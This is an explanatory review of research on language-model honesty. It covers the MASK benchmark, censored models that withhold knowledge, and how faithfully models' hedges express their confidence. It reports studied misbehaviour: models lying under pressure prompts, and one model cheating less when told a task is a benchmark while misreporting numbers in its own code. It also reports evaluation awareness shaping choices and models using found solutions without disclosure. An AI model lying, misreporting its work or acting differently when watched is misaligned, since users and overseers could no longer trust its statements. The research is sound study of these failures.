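Sadi and colleagues consider the results consistent with the argument that accuracy-based tests encourage guessing. But the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on a third of the vague questions, and scoring by accuracy alone would not reward either response. The study shows that these models often guess without saying so, but because it did not examine how they had been trained, it can't establish that benchmarks caused this behavior.

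## Honesty as agreement between statements and beliefs

The models in Sadi and colleagues' study often guessed without saying so. This is dishonest if honesty requires a model to admit what it does not know, but not necessarily if honesty only requires that its statements do not contradict its beliefs.

In the running example, the model contradicts its beliefs on Q3 and Q4, and hides its ignorance on Q8 and Q9 by guessing. Fixing one of these failures does not necessarily fix the other, since a model that learned to say "I don't know" on Q8 and Q9 might still lie on Q3.

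Some definitions of honesty include more than agreement between statements and beliefs. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's definition includes asserting only what the model believes, not guessing when confidence is low, and not creating false impressions. But Anthropic tests separately for factual hallucinations, errors on questions with false premises, and lying under pressure, and reports the results under different headings. Ren and colleagues use "honesty" only for agreement between statements and beliefs, and class "expressing known unknowns" with research on truthfulness.

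### Four combinations of belief and statement

Suppose Q3 asks for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Canberra" every time, but writes "Sydney" when a travel company asks for a caption to match a brochure that names Sydney as the capital. On Q7, the model still writes "Mercury" when the planetarium wants "Mars".

| | Statement matches belief | Statement contradicts belief |
|---|---|---|
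| **True belief** | Q1: a correct answer that holds up under pressure | Q3: writes "Sydney" but believes Canberra |
| **False belief** | Q7: writes "Mercury" and believes it | writes "Mars" or "Venus" but believes Mercury |

A test that only checked statements against the facts would mark Q3 and Q7 as the same kind of error, although only Q3 is a lie. It would also miss lies that happen to be true. For example, if the planetarium had advertised Venus and the model wrote "Venus" to please it, the caption would be true but would still contradict the model's belief.

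### How the MASK benchmark works

Ren and colleagues' benchmark is called MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and kept 500 private to detect models that do well only on the public ones. Each example goes through five steps.

1. The tester starts with a proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
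2. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt. For this proposition, it might ask for a press statement for an official who has promised that poverty is below 5%.
3. In separate conversations, the tester asks the neutral questions that establish the model's belief (one direct question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, two related ones).
4. Another language model, the judge, records which answer each response gives to the proposition. Noncommittal wording such as "some people say" counts as no clear answer.
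5. A program checks whether the neutral answers are consistent. If they are, it compares this belief with the statement made under pressure to detect a lie, and with the fact to measure accuracy.

Ren and colleagues split the last two steps because judges were unreliable when asked directly whether a statement and a belief matched.

The program labels each example honest, a lie, or neither. "Neither" covers evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief. The main honesty score is the share of examples that are not lies, so it includes the "neither" examples.

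The pressure prompts fall into six types. Scale Labs, which helped build the benchmark, lists each type's share of the private set on its *MASK* leaderboard.

| Type of prompt | What it tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Provided facts | whether the model gives a user a false account of facts in its instructions | 27.0% |
| Known facts | whether it misreports widely documented facts | 20.6% |
| Continuations | whether it continues a draft that contains falsehoods | 20.6% |
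| Disinformation | whether it writes misinformation on request | 12.4% |
| Doubling down | whether it repeats a falsehood it has already told | 11.0% |
| Statistics | whether it invents or alters figures | 8.4% |

For provided facts, the tester skips the neutral questions and assumes that the model believes what its instructions tell it.

### Results in 2025

Ren and colleagues report testing 30 models, although their full table lists 32. Among the ten in their main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. Grok 2's beliefs were correct on 72.5% of the examples, so ignorance was not its main problem.

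They also compared scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for 27 models. Its Spearman correlation was 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. The 27 models came from only five families, and models in a family often share training methods, so they provide less evidence than 27 unrelated models would.

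Ren and colleagues checked the scoring in two ways. They compared the automated results with their own hand labels for 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had responded, a question meant to take it out of its assigned role and find out, in effect, whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest.

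Ren and colleagues also asked models to choose between outcomes, including honest ones such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside and dishonest ones such as falsifying a financial report. Models whose choices favoured honest outcomes lied less often on MASK. The correlation was −51.9% across all examples, and stronger after excluding those where the model had no consistent belief. This suggests that MASK measures something more general than reactions to its own prompts, although a model's choices in a questionnaire are also only statements.

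### Scores since then

Several later models score much higher. Scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses the private examples, range from about 42% to 96%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scores 88.3% in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), but Code World Model and most of the other models compared there score around 45%.

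The link between honesty and compute has become less clear. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a June 2026 preview of one person's replication, adds seven newer models. Accuracy still rises with compute. Most of the new models also fit the earlier trend of honesty falling as compute rises, but two are much more honest than that trend predicts and are among the most accurate. The preview gives no figures, and training compute for closed models is an estimate, so it is better evidence that the trend has exceptions than of the trend's current strength.

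These exceptions support Ren and colleagues' explanation that honesty depends on how developers design and train a model, not just on its general ability. Interventions on individual models also support this explanation. A prompt telling Llama 2 models to be honest raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score by 12.2 points and the 13-billion version's by 8.8. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. Its best method raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, with the largest gains on known and provided facts and smaller ones on statistics.

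More reasoning has no consistent effect on honesty scores. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1% with extended reasoning and 72.3% without it. o3-mini scores 49.7%, 48.9% and 46.8% as its reasoning effort increases, but these differences are within the margin of error.

The judge's errors matter more for models with high scores. A model that scores 95% lies on 5% of examples, but the automated and manual labels disagreed on 13.6% of the examples in the 2025 check. Small differences between leading models may therefore come from the judge's errors, unless a newer judge makes fewer mistakes or makes the same ones for every model.

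The 2025 finding that leading models readily lie under pressure therefore no longer holds for some developers' models, but these developers' scores do not improve with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model scored lower than Anthropic's other recent models.

### Why unstable answers raise the score

A model without a consistent belief cannot lie under MASK's definition, so unstable answers raise its honesty score. Scale Labs acknowledges this effect and reports that evasive responses and responses without a consistent belief make up about 25% to 35% of the total.

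In the running example, the result depends on how many of the five resamples must agree before an answer counts as a belief. If three must agree, the model holds seven beliefs and contradicts two of them, on Q3 and Q4. It has no belief about Q8 or Q9, where only two resamples agree, or about Q10, where it abstains.

| Resamples that must agree | Beliefs held | Lies | Honesty score | Lies as a share of beliefs | Accuracy of beliefs, over all ten questions |
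|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 2/7 = 29% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 2 | 80% | 2/6 = 33% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 90% | 1/5 = 20% | 40% |

The model's responses are identical in every row. Under the strictest rule, the model no longer counts as having a belief on Q4 because one resample differed, so its contradiction on Q4 no longer counts as a lie. Accuracy falls because MASK counts a missing belief as inaccurate. Instability therefore raises the honesty score and lowers the accuracy score, which could make accurate models look less honest than inaccurate ones even if they were equally willing to lie.

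MASK requires all the neutral answers to agree, but it asks the direct question only three times. If the model has an 80% chance of giving its usual answer to Q4 each time, the chance that it does so all three times is 0.8³, or 51%, so the test would detect the lie on Q4 in only about half of its runs. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would give three matching answers a quarter of the time, although the two related questions should expose some of these guesses.

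Software details also matter. The replication used a public version of MASK in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute. Users had found that this version's belief check was stricter than the original's, and the developer fixed the problem. An overly strict check would tend to raise honesty scores by leaving fewer beliefs for the model to contradict.

Ren and colleagues address the problem in an appendix, with a normalised score that leaves out examples where the model has no belief. With that score, the correlation between honesty and compute is still negative but weaker. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives both scores. The normalised score is fairer to models with stable beliefs, but it tests each model on a different set of examples. A weak model's set may contain mainly the best-known facts.

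Ren and colleagues' full results also show how much the "neither" group matters. The last column below gives lies as a share of the responses that were clearly honest or clearly lies. Like the normalised score, it excludes cases with missing beliefs, but it also excludes evasive replies. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
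| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9 | 15.4 | 68.7 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.7 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.5 | 47.7 | 25.8 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.2 | 49.2 | 27.6 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 36 |

Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lying rate of the models tested, half that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when its belief and statement are both clear, it lies about half the time, compared with about a third for Claude. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the lying rate more than triples, but the share of lies among clear cases rises only from 49% to 68%. Much of the apparent decline in honesty therefore comes from a drop in unclear cases, which are classed as "neither".

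Statements made under pressure can also vary between runs. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied even once. This raised the lying rate from 15.4% to 41.1% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but only from 49.2% to 61.9% for Qwen2.5 72B. The large model tended to lie on the same prompts each time, while the small model's lies were scattered across many prompts. Ren and colleagues found no correlation with compute when they combined this stricter measure with the normalised score. The evidence that honesty fails to improve with scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gets worse.

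### False answers to neutral questions

MASK also assumes that a model's statements match its beliefs when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie. Ren and colleagues defend this assumption by citing research in which models used the same fact across different prompts, and their own finding that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. But a model trained to repeat a falsehood would probably give consistent answers too.

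Several Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, China's treatment of the Uyghurs and the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies such models. They often refuse or state falsehoods when asked about these subjects, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

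The study used two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 topics, kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for the main test. To establish the facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics. They kept only facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another model verified, which left more than 1,500 facts.

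The "honesty score" rates how accurate and complete a response is, so it measures what most researchers would call truthfulness. The evidence about honesty comes from comparing a model's normal responses with the information it can produce under other conditions.

One such condition was fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics. Across ten responses to each question, the original 8-billion-parameter model stated 26% of the facts and the fine-tuned version stated 73%. The training data did not contain these facts, so the original model must already have contained them. Other methods also worked, including placing 16 other questions with truthful answers before the question and having the model continue a text in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. These two methods were also effective on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1, but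 no method removed every falsehood.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models to judge their own responses. When the prompt presented a response as another model's work, the censored models distinguished truthful responses from untruthful ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. The models could therefore identify many of their own false answers as false.

The models were less reliable when a follow-up question asked whether their last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements. The larger model's answers were informative, but it also reported errors in some truthful responses. The smaller model reported errors more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. GPT-4o's good results on MASK when asked whether it had lied may therefore not carry over to other models, particularly if their training discourages them from telling the truth in that conversation.

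These results do not prove that a model knows an answer is false when it gives it. Recognising a mistake in a finished text can be easier than avoiding it, and models can sometimes recognise ordinary errors too. Casademunt and colleagues also excluded responses whose accuracy was ambiguous, which made the judging task easier. The amount of correct information the models gave in other conditions is stronger evidence that they were withholding knowledge.

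MASK would miss this kind of dishonesty, because it can detect a lie only if the neutral questions reveal the model's actual belief. If a censored model gave the same false answer to every neutral question and repeated it under pressure, MASK would record an honest statement of a false belief, as on Q7 in the running example. If the model sometimes gave the true answer and sometimes the censored one, MASK would record no belief, as on Q8.

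### Lying or following instructions

Another objection is that some responses that MASK counts as lies may be obedience or role-play. An actor who says something false on stage does not intend the audience to believe it. Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie requires an intention to make someone believe the statement, but they did not check each response for this intention. Instead, they chose realistic situations in which a false statement could deceive someone, and excluded obvious fiction and trivial requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

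Some prompts are still open requests for a falsehood. Scale Labs says that direct requests for the model to take a position that contradicts its belief make up 15% to 25% of most types of prompt and about half of the disinformation prompts. A user who requests a false article knows that it is false, so the model is not deceiving the user, although the article might deceive its readers.

Claude Mythos 5.1's lower score illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic says the score is lower because the model more readily follows system prompts (background instructions that set up a conversation) that call for false claims, such as that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's reasoning identifies such a claim as false, but its answer still makes the claim, partly on the grounds that the request is "low-harm".

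In a separate audit, Anthropic had other AI models carry out about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1 in simulated scenarios. The audit found the model somewhat more honest than earlier ones. It was less likely to falsely claim to have finished a task, and less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them too readily. This is compatible with the MASK result because MASK measures whether a model will make false statements when a prompt encourages them, while several of the audit's measures concern unprompted misleading behaviour.

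Asking a model afterwards whether it lied does not resolve the objection either, since an actor would also admit that the lines were false. A better test would vary who could be deceived. If a model writes a conspiracy theory for a clearly labelled novel but refuses to write it as a news report, it is probably role-playing. If it writes both just as readily, the distinction between role-playing and lying does not protect people who read the news report. A planned follow-up to the replication would study how to separate deceptiveness from role-playing and following instructions.

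### Lies of omission

MASK deliberately covers only explicit falsehoods. If the travel company asks the model to avoid naming Australia's capital and the model writes "Australia's most famous city", a reader may wrongly assume that the phrase refers to the capital. MASK would count this response as evasive because it contains no clear answer. It would also count a refusal to write the caption as evasive, even though a refusal misleads nobody.

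Anthropic tests one kind of omission with programming tasks whose solution is already in the files, such as in a newer version of the software. The test measures how often the model uses that solution without telling the user where it came from. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so more often, although it scored better than Mythos 5.1 on MASK, another test of honesty.

Other datasets cover more kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes Liar's Bench, which includes strategic omission, misrepresentation, and evasion through true but irrelevant statements. To cover all of these with a single honesty score, testers must decide how serious an omission is compared with an outright lie.

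### Behaviour outside the test

MASK's examples mostly involve short exchanges, so its scores may not predict what a model does in longer tasks. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a social game as the "imposter", a role that requires deceiving the other players, and found no statistically significant relationship. GPT-5, for example, scored high on MASK but won about as often as the average model. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The tests also differ in that MASK measures willingness to lie under pressure, while winning the game requires skill at deception when the rules call for it.

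A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Ren and colleagues tried to make MASK's prompts realistic, for example by avoiding placeholder names such as "John Doe", but newer models may still recognise them as tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers used in its own code, which at first made it look as if it had not cheated.

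peralice describes these results as tentative, and they come from a few days' work on programming tasks, not from MASK. But Anthropic has also found signs that awareness of testing affects its models' choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a company analysis that used models' internal activity to look for such effects. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the analysis linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema points out that Anthropic does not say how much these choices changed the results, or in which direction. One way to find out for MASK would be to run the same pressure prompts with and without a line saying that they are a test, and compare the lying rates.

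## Whether expressed confidence matches the model's own confidence

A model can state its real belief and still misrepresent how sure it is. On Q8 in the running example, only two of five resamples agree with the model's answer. If the model states that answer without qualification, the reader can't tell that it would probably give a different one if asked again.

Faithful expression of confidence is agreement between the confidence a model's words convey and its internal confidence. Calibration instead compares confidence with correctness.

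### Scoring one answer

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the usual score. Yona and colleagues divide a response into assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion, judging only from the response. Internal confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the assertion. For a response R with n assertions,

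faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness(Aᵢ) − confidence(Aᵢ)|.

A language model rates how confident the wording sounds and checks 20 new answers for contradictions. Yona and colleagues look for contradictions rather than any difference between answers because models often vary the level of detail. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" are different answers to where Barack Obama was born, but both can be true.

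Suppose the imaginary model answers the question about moons with "Saturn is a gas giant. It probably has the most known moons." Readers take "probably" to mean about 0.7. Of the 20 new answers, none contradicts the first sentence and eight contradict the second.

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn is a gas giant. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| It probably has the most known moons. | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

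The average gap is 0.05, so faithfulness is 0.95. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.4 and the score would fall to 0.8. Unnecessary hedging also lowers the score, since "Saturn is probably a gas giant" would have a gap of 0.3. Because the score is an average, a long answer can score high despite an overstatement. If five of six sentences match the model's confidence exactly and the sixth has a gap of 0.4, the response still scores 0.93.

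### Why the dataset score averages over confidence levels

Suppose the imaginary model gives all nine answers without hedging. If every resample that disagrees counts as a contradiction, its faithfulness is 1.0 on five questions, 0.8 on Q4, 0.6 on Q6, and 0.4 on Q8 and Q9. The mean is 0.8, which is high for a model that never expresses doubt. The model scores this well only because it is usually consistent on these questions.

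Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of internal confidence and weight each band equally to get a score they call conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. In the running example, the four levels that occur give (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4, or 0.7. If the model's confidence covered the whole range from 0 to 1, never hedging would score 0.5, which they use as a baseline.

But uninformative wording can score well above that baseline. A model that described every answer as "about even" would always have a decisiveness of 0.5. The gap between its decisiveness and its internal confidence would average 0.25 over the full range of confidence, giving a cMFG of 0.75. Testers should therefore also report whether decisiveness rises with internal confidence, which it doesn't when a model hedges every answer equally.

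### Faithful but miscalibrated, and the reverse

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get five right. Each model gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, so its internal confidence is 1.0 for every answer. Model A never hedges, while a developer has trained model B to call every answer "about even".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 1.0 | 1.0 |
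| Confidence its words convey | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calibration error of its words | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average faithfulness of its responses | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Model A faithfully expresses confidence that is too high for its accuracy, as the imaginary model does on Q7 when it answers without hedging that Mercury is the hottest planet. Model B's words match its accuracy but misrepresent its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model trained on conspiracy theories has high internal confidence in a falsehood but would have to hedge it heavily to be calibrated. The two goals coincide when internal confidence is calibrated, because words that match it then also match accuracy.

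A user would have good reason to prefer model B, whose output at least comes with a warning that half its answers are wrong. But the warning is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that a model that cannot distinguish its true answers from its false ones can only be calibrated in this way, whereas information about its own consistency is in principle always available to it.

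Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. They would treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to check. Unlike abstention, hedging lets the model give its uncertain answers, many of which are right. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5%. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it must withhold about 28%.

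Faithful hedging would not help with Q7, though. A reader who believed the answer that Mercury is the hottest planet would still be misled. The 2026 paper classes such errors as "honest mistakes", which a model can avoid only by learning more.

### What prompting achieves

The five Gemini and GPT models in the 2024 study never hedged under an ordinary prompt, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including trivia, science, mathematics and questions with no answer. The models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of four simple instructions for each dataset. No wording worked best for every model.

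Liu and colleagues then had a language model write more elaborate instructions, a method they also call MetaFaith. The most effective ones told the model that it was highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. Liu and colleagues also tested versions without the claim about self-awareness. These are the average scores on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works:

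| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging language only | Hedging language and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The claim about self-awareness helped, but each model made at least half of its improvement without it. A model could also get the highest score, 0.75, by calling everything "about even". The models may not have done this, but judging by the score alone, much of the gain could have come from hedging more often, whether or not the hedges were in the right places.

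In the tests with simpler instructions, models showed little sign of hedging more when their internal confidence was lower. Liu and colleagues correlated average decisiveness with average internal confidence across datasets, and the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time, which suggests that the wording is useful to readers but not that it matches the model's internal confidence.

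### Correlations with accuracy and calibration

Liu and colleagues also correlated cMFG with accuracy and with two measures of how well internal confidence predicts correctness, expected calibration error and the Brier score. They had about 50 results per model, one for each combination of dataset and prompt.

| cMFG correlated with | Lowest of 16 models | Highest of 16 models | Models with a positive correlation |
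|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.61 | 0.52 | 5 |
| Calibration error | −0.31 | 0.58 | 13 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.66 | 16 |

Lower calibration errors and Brier scores are better, so the positive correlations mean that models tended to score higher on faithfulness where their internal confidence was a worse guide to correctness. Liu and colleagues describe the correlations with these two measures as mostly weak, below 0.25 in size, but only half of the 32 are that small. Faithfulness is no substitute for calibration, though the two are somewhat related.

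One possible explanation is that models hedge more on difficult datasets. The extra hedging would raise cMFG above the score for never hedging, even if the hedges were poorly placed, and the harder questions would worsen the Brier score. The measures also share the same estimate of internal confidence, so errors in that estimate could produce some of the correlation. The results for one model reuse the same ten datasets, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent tests would.

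### Whether models use hedges in their own way

These scores depend on how people interpret hedging words. A model might use "perhaps" when it is almost certain and "probably" when it is guessing. People would misread it at first, but they could learn what it means by each word if it used them consistently.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility on 11 datasets with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences containing it. If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value of "perhaps" is 0.8. They calculated a value for sentences without a hedge in the same way.

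These values were fairly stable within a dataset. When Liu and Cohan used them to predict internal confidence on new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A user who learned what "perhaps" meant in a model's answers about science could therefore misread it in answers about films.

The expressions also had similar values within a dataset, with a standard deviation typically only 8% to 29% of the mean. For a given model, the expressions often kept much the same order across datasets, but this was largely because the values for unhedged sentences were distinct from those for hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely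 changed for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

For most models, then, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. Larger models within a family generally used each expression more consistently, but did not distinguish more clearly between different expressions. The study asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, so models might convey finer differences in longer explanations.

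Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a prompt based on MetaFaith. The values of the hedging expressions moved closer together for all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. One would expect this if the prompt encourages hedging in general more than it helps a model choose the right hedge, but the study did not test that explanation directly.

### Teaching a model to report its own agreement

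Training offers another approach. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, developed a method called EliCal, short for "elicitation-then-calibration". It works in two stages:

1. The model answers each of more than 560,000 questions once with its most probable answer and 20 times at random. A small added component learns to predict, from the model's internal activity at the end of the question, how many of the random answers will agree with the most probable one. This requires no correct answers.
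2. The same component then trains on 1,000 questions with known answers, and learns to predict the share of the model's responses that will be correct.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on five datasets used in training and five new ones were:

| Method | AUROC, training datasets | AUROC, new datasets | Calibration error, training datasets | Calibration error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
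| First stage only | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 labelled questions only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Both stages | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Training on labels for all 560,000 questions gave an AUROC of 0.86 on both groups, so EliCal came close to that result with far fewer labels. The first stage alone predicted correctness about as well as sampling did, without needing 20 answers per question.

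Ni and colleagues call both stages "honesty alignment", but the two have different aims. The first teaches the component to report the model's own consistency. The second changes that report to match accuracy, which can make it less faithful. On Q7, a perfect first-stage report would be 1.0, because the model always answers Mercury. The second stage would ideally lower it to 0, because that answer is always wrong.

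EliCal also produces a number before the model answers and does not change the model's words, so a developer would still have to turn the number into a suitable hedge. Like P(IK), the number does not depend on which answer the model then gives.

### Uncertainty in the internal confidence itself

All of this work estimates a model's internal confidence from repeated answers, so errors in that estimate affect the faithfulness scores. Even a perfectly faithful model would score below 1 on average because of sampling error. If its true confidence is 0.6 and its wording conveys exactly 0.6, an estimate from 20 random samples will miss by about 0.09 on average, which gives an average score of about 0.91.

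Faithfulness also depends on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the imaginary model answer "Saturn" more often, which raises the faithfulness of an unhedged "Saturn" from 0.6 to about 0.78 with no change to the model or its wording. Liu and colleagues report obtaining the comparison answers with beam search, which lists the most probable strings instead of drawing them at random. If the list contained "Saturn", "Jupiter" and "Uranus" once each, Saturn's share would be one in three.

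Testers must also decide how to score a resample that neither supports nor contradicts an assertion. Yona and colleagues' original rule counts it as no contradiction, while Liu and colleagues' rule counts it as half a contradiction. In the two-sentence example, if none of the resamples mentioned gas giants, the second rule would lower the confidence in "Saturn is a gas giant" from 1.0 to 0.5 and the faithfulness of the whole response from 0.95 to 0.70.

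In an appendix, Liu and colleagues replaced sampling with other estimates of confidence, and the effect of prompting on GPT-4o mini reversed. On PopQA, a simple instruction to hedge raised the model's cMFG from 0.50 to 0.57 when they used sampling, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.44 when they used the probability of the answer's tokens. They prefer sampling partly because the other estimates agreed poorly with the models' wording. That is a weak reason, because the test is meant to measure whether the wording agrees with internal confidence.

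The same problem affects the finding that methods designed to improve calibration can harm faithfulness. One such method, SAR, estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to tokens that matter most to the meaning. With SAR, GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA was only 0.13. But SAR changes the confidence estimate, not the answer's wording, so the low score may only mean that SAR's confidence estimates differ from those based on sampling.

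Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contained a hallucination. This would require almost the largest possible gap between the models' expressed confidence and their own confidence throughout the test. The scores seem more likely to reflect a fault in the measurement than the models' behaviour.

Even a better estimate of a model's confidence wouldn't show whether its words depend on its internal state. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its hedges would often match its confidence, because models tend to be less consistent about obscure subjects, but the model would be responding to the question rather than to its own uncertainty. Researchers could check for this by training the model on a few obscure facts until it answers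 questions about them consistently, then testing whether it stops hedging on those questions but still hedges on similar ones.

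## Output instability as a warning of error

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be used to estimate its internal confidence, and disagreement can warn of an error. If a model says that Saturn has the most known moons and later says that Jupiter does, at least one answer is wrong, which is clear without looking up the facts. Consistent answers are not necessarily correct, however, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

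### Resampling and rewording

A tester can look for instability by resampling or by rewording. In resampling, the tester repeats the same prompt and the software draws tokens at random. In rewording, the tester changes the prompt but not its meaning, and the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so any change in the answer comes from the wording, apart from rounding effects.

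These tests can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model gives "Saturn" a probability of 0.51 and "Jupiter" 0.49. Resampling shows an almost even split. Greedy decoding always gives "Saturn", until a small change in the wording makes "Jupiter" more probable. Another model might give "Saturn" 0.99 under one wording and "Jupiter" 0.99 under another. Resampling either prompt would make the model look certain, and only rewording would expose the conflict.

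### Agreement and semantic entropy

The simplest measure is modal agreement, the share of answers that belong to the most common group. For k answers a₁, …, a_k to a question x,

agreement(x) = maxₐ |{i : aᵢ = a}| / k.

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) apply this formula to a model's greedy answers to k paraphrases of a prompt and call the result paraphrase consistency. The formula also works for resampled answers.

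Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. The tester groups the answers by meaning, finds the share p_c in each group, and calculates

H(x) = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

On Q8 in the running example, two of the five resamples match the model's answer, so agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. If the other three all differ from one another, the split is 2-1-1-1 and semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the split were 2-2-1, agreement would still be 0.4, but entropy would fall to 1.05 nats because there would be three distinct answers instead of four. On Q7, where every resample is "Mercury", agreement is 1 and entropy is 0.

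Two answers usually go into the same group if each implies the other. This rule can separate answers that are both true, because "Honolulu" implies "Hawaii" but not the reverse. Two long responses rarely say exactly the same thing, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and checks whether each of 25 resamples supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Entropy over those three groups measures disagreement about the claim.

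### Does the spread of answers match the spread of belief?

Treating instability as uncertainty assumes that the share of samples giving each answer equals the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. It need not hold. A person who thought "Saturn" was 60% likely to be right would probably say "Saturn" every time, not six times in ten as the imaginary model does.

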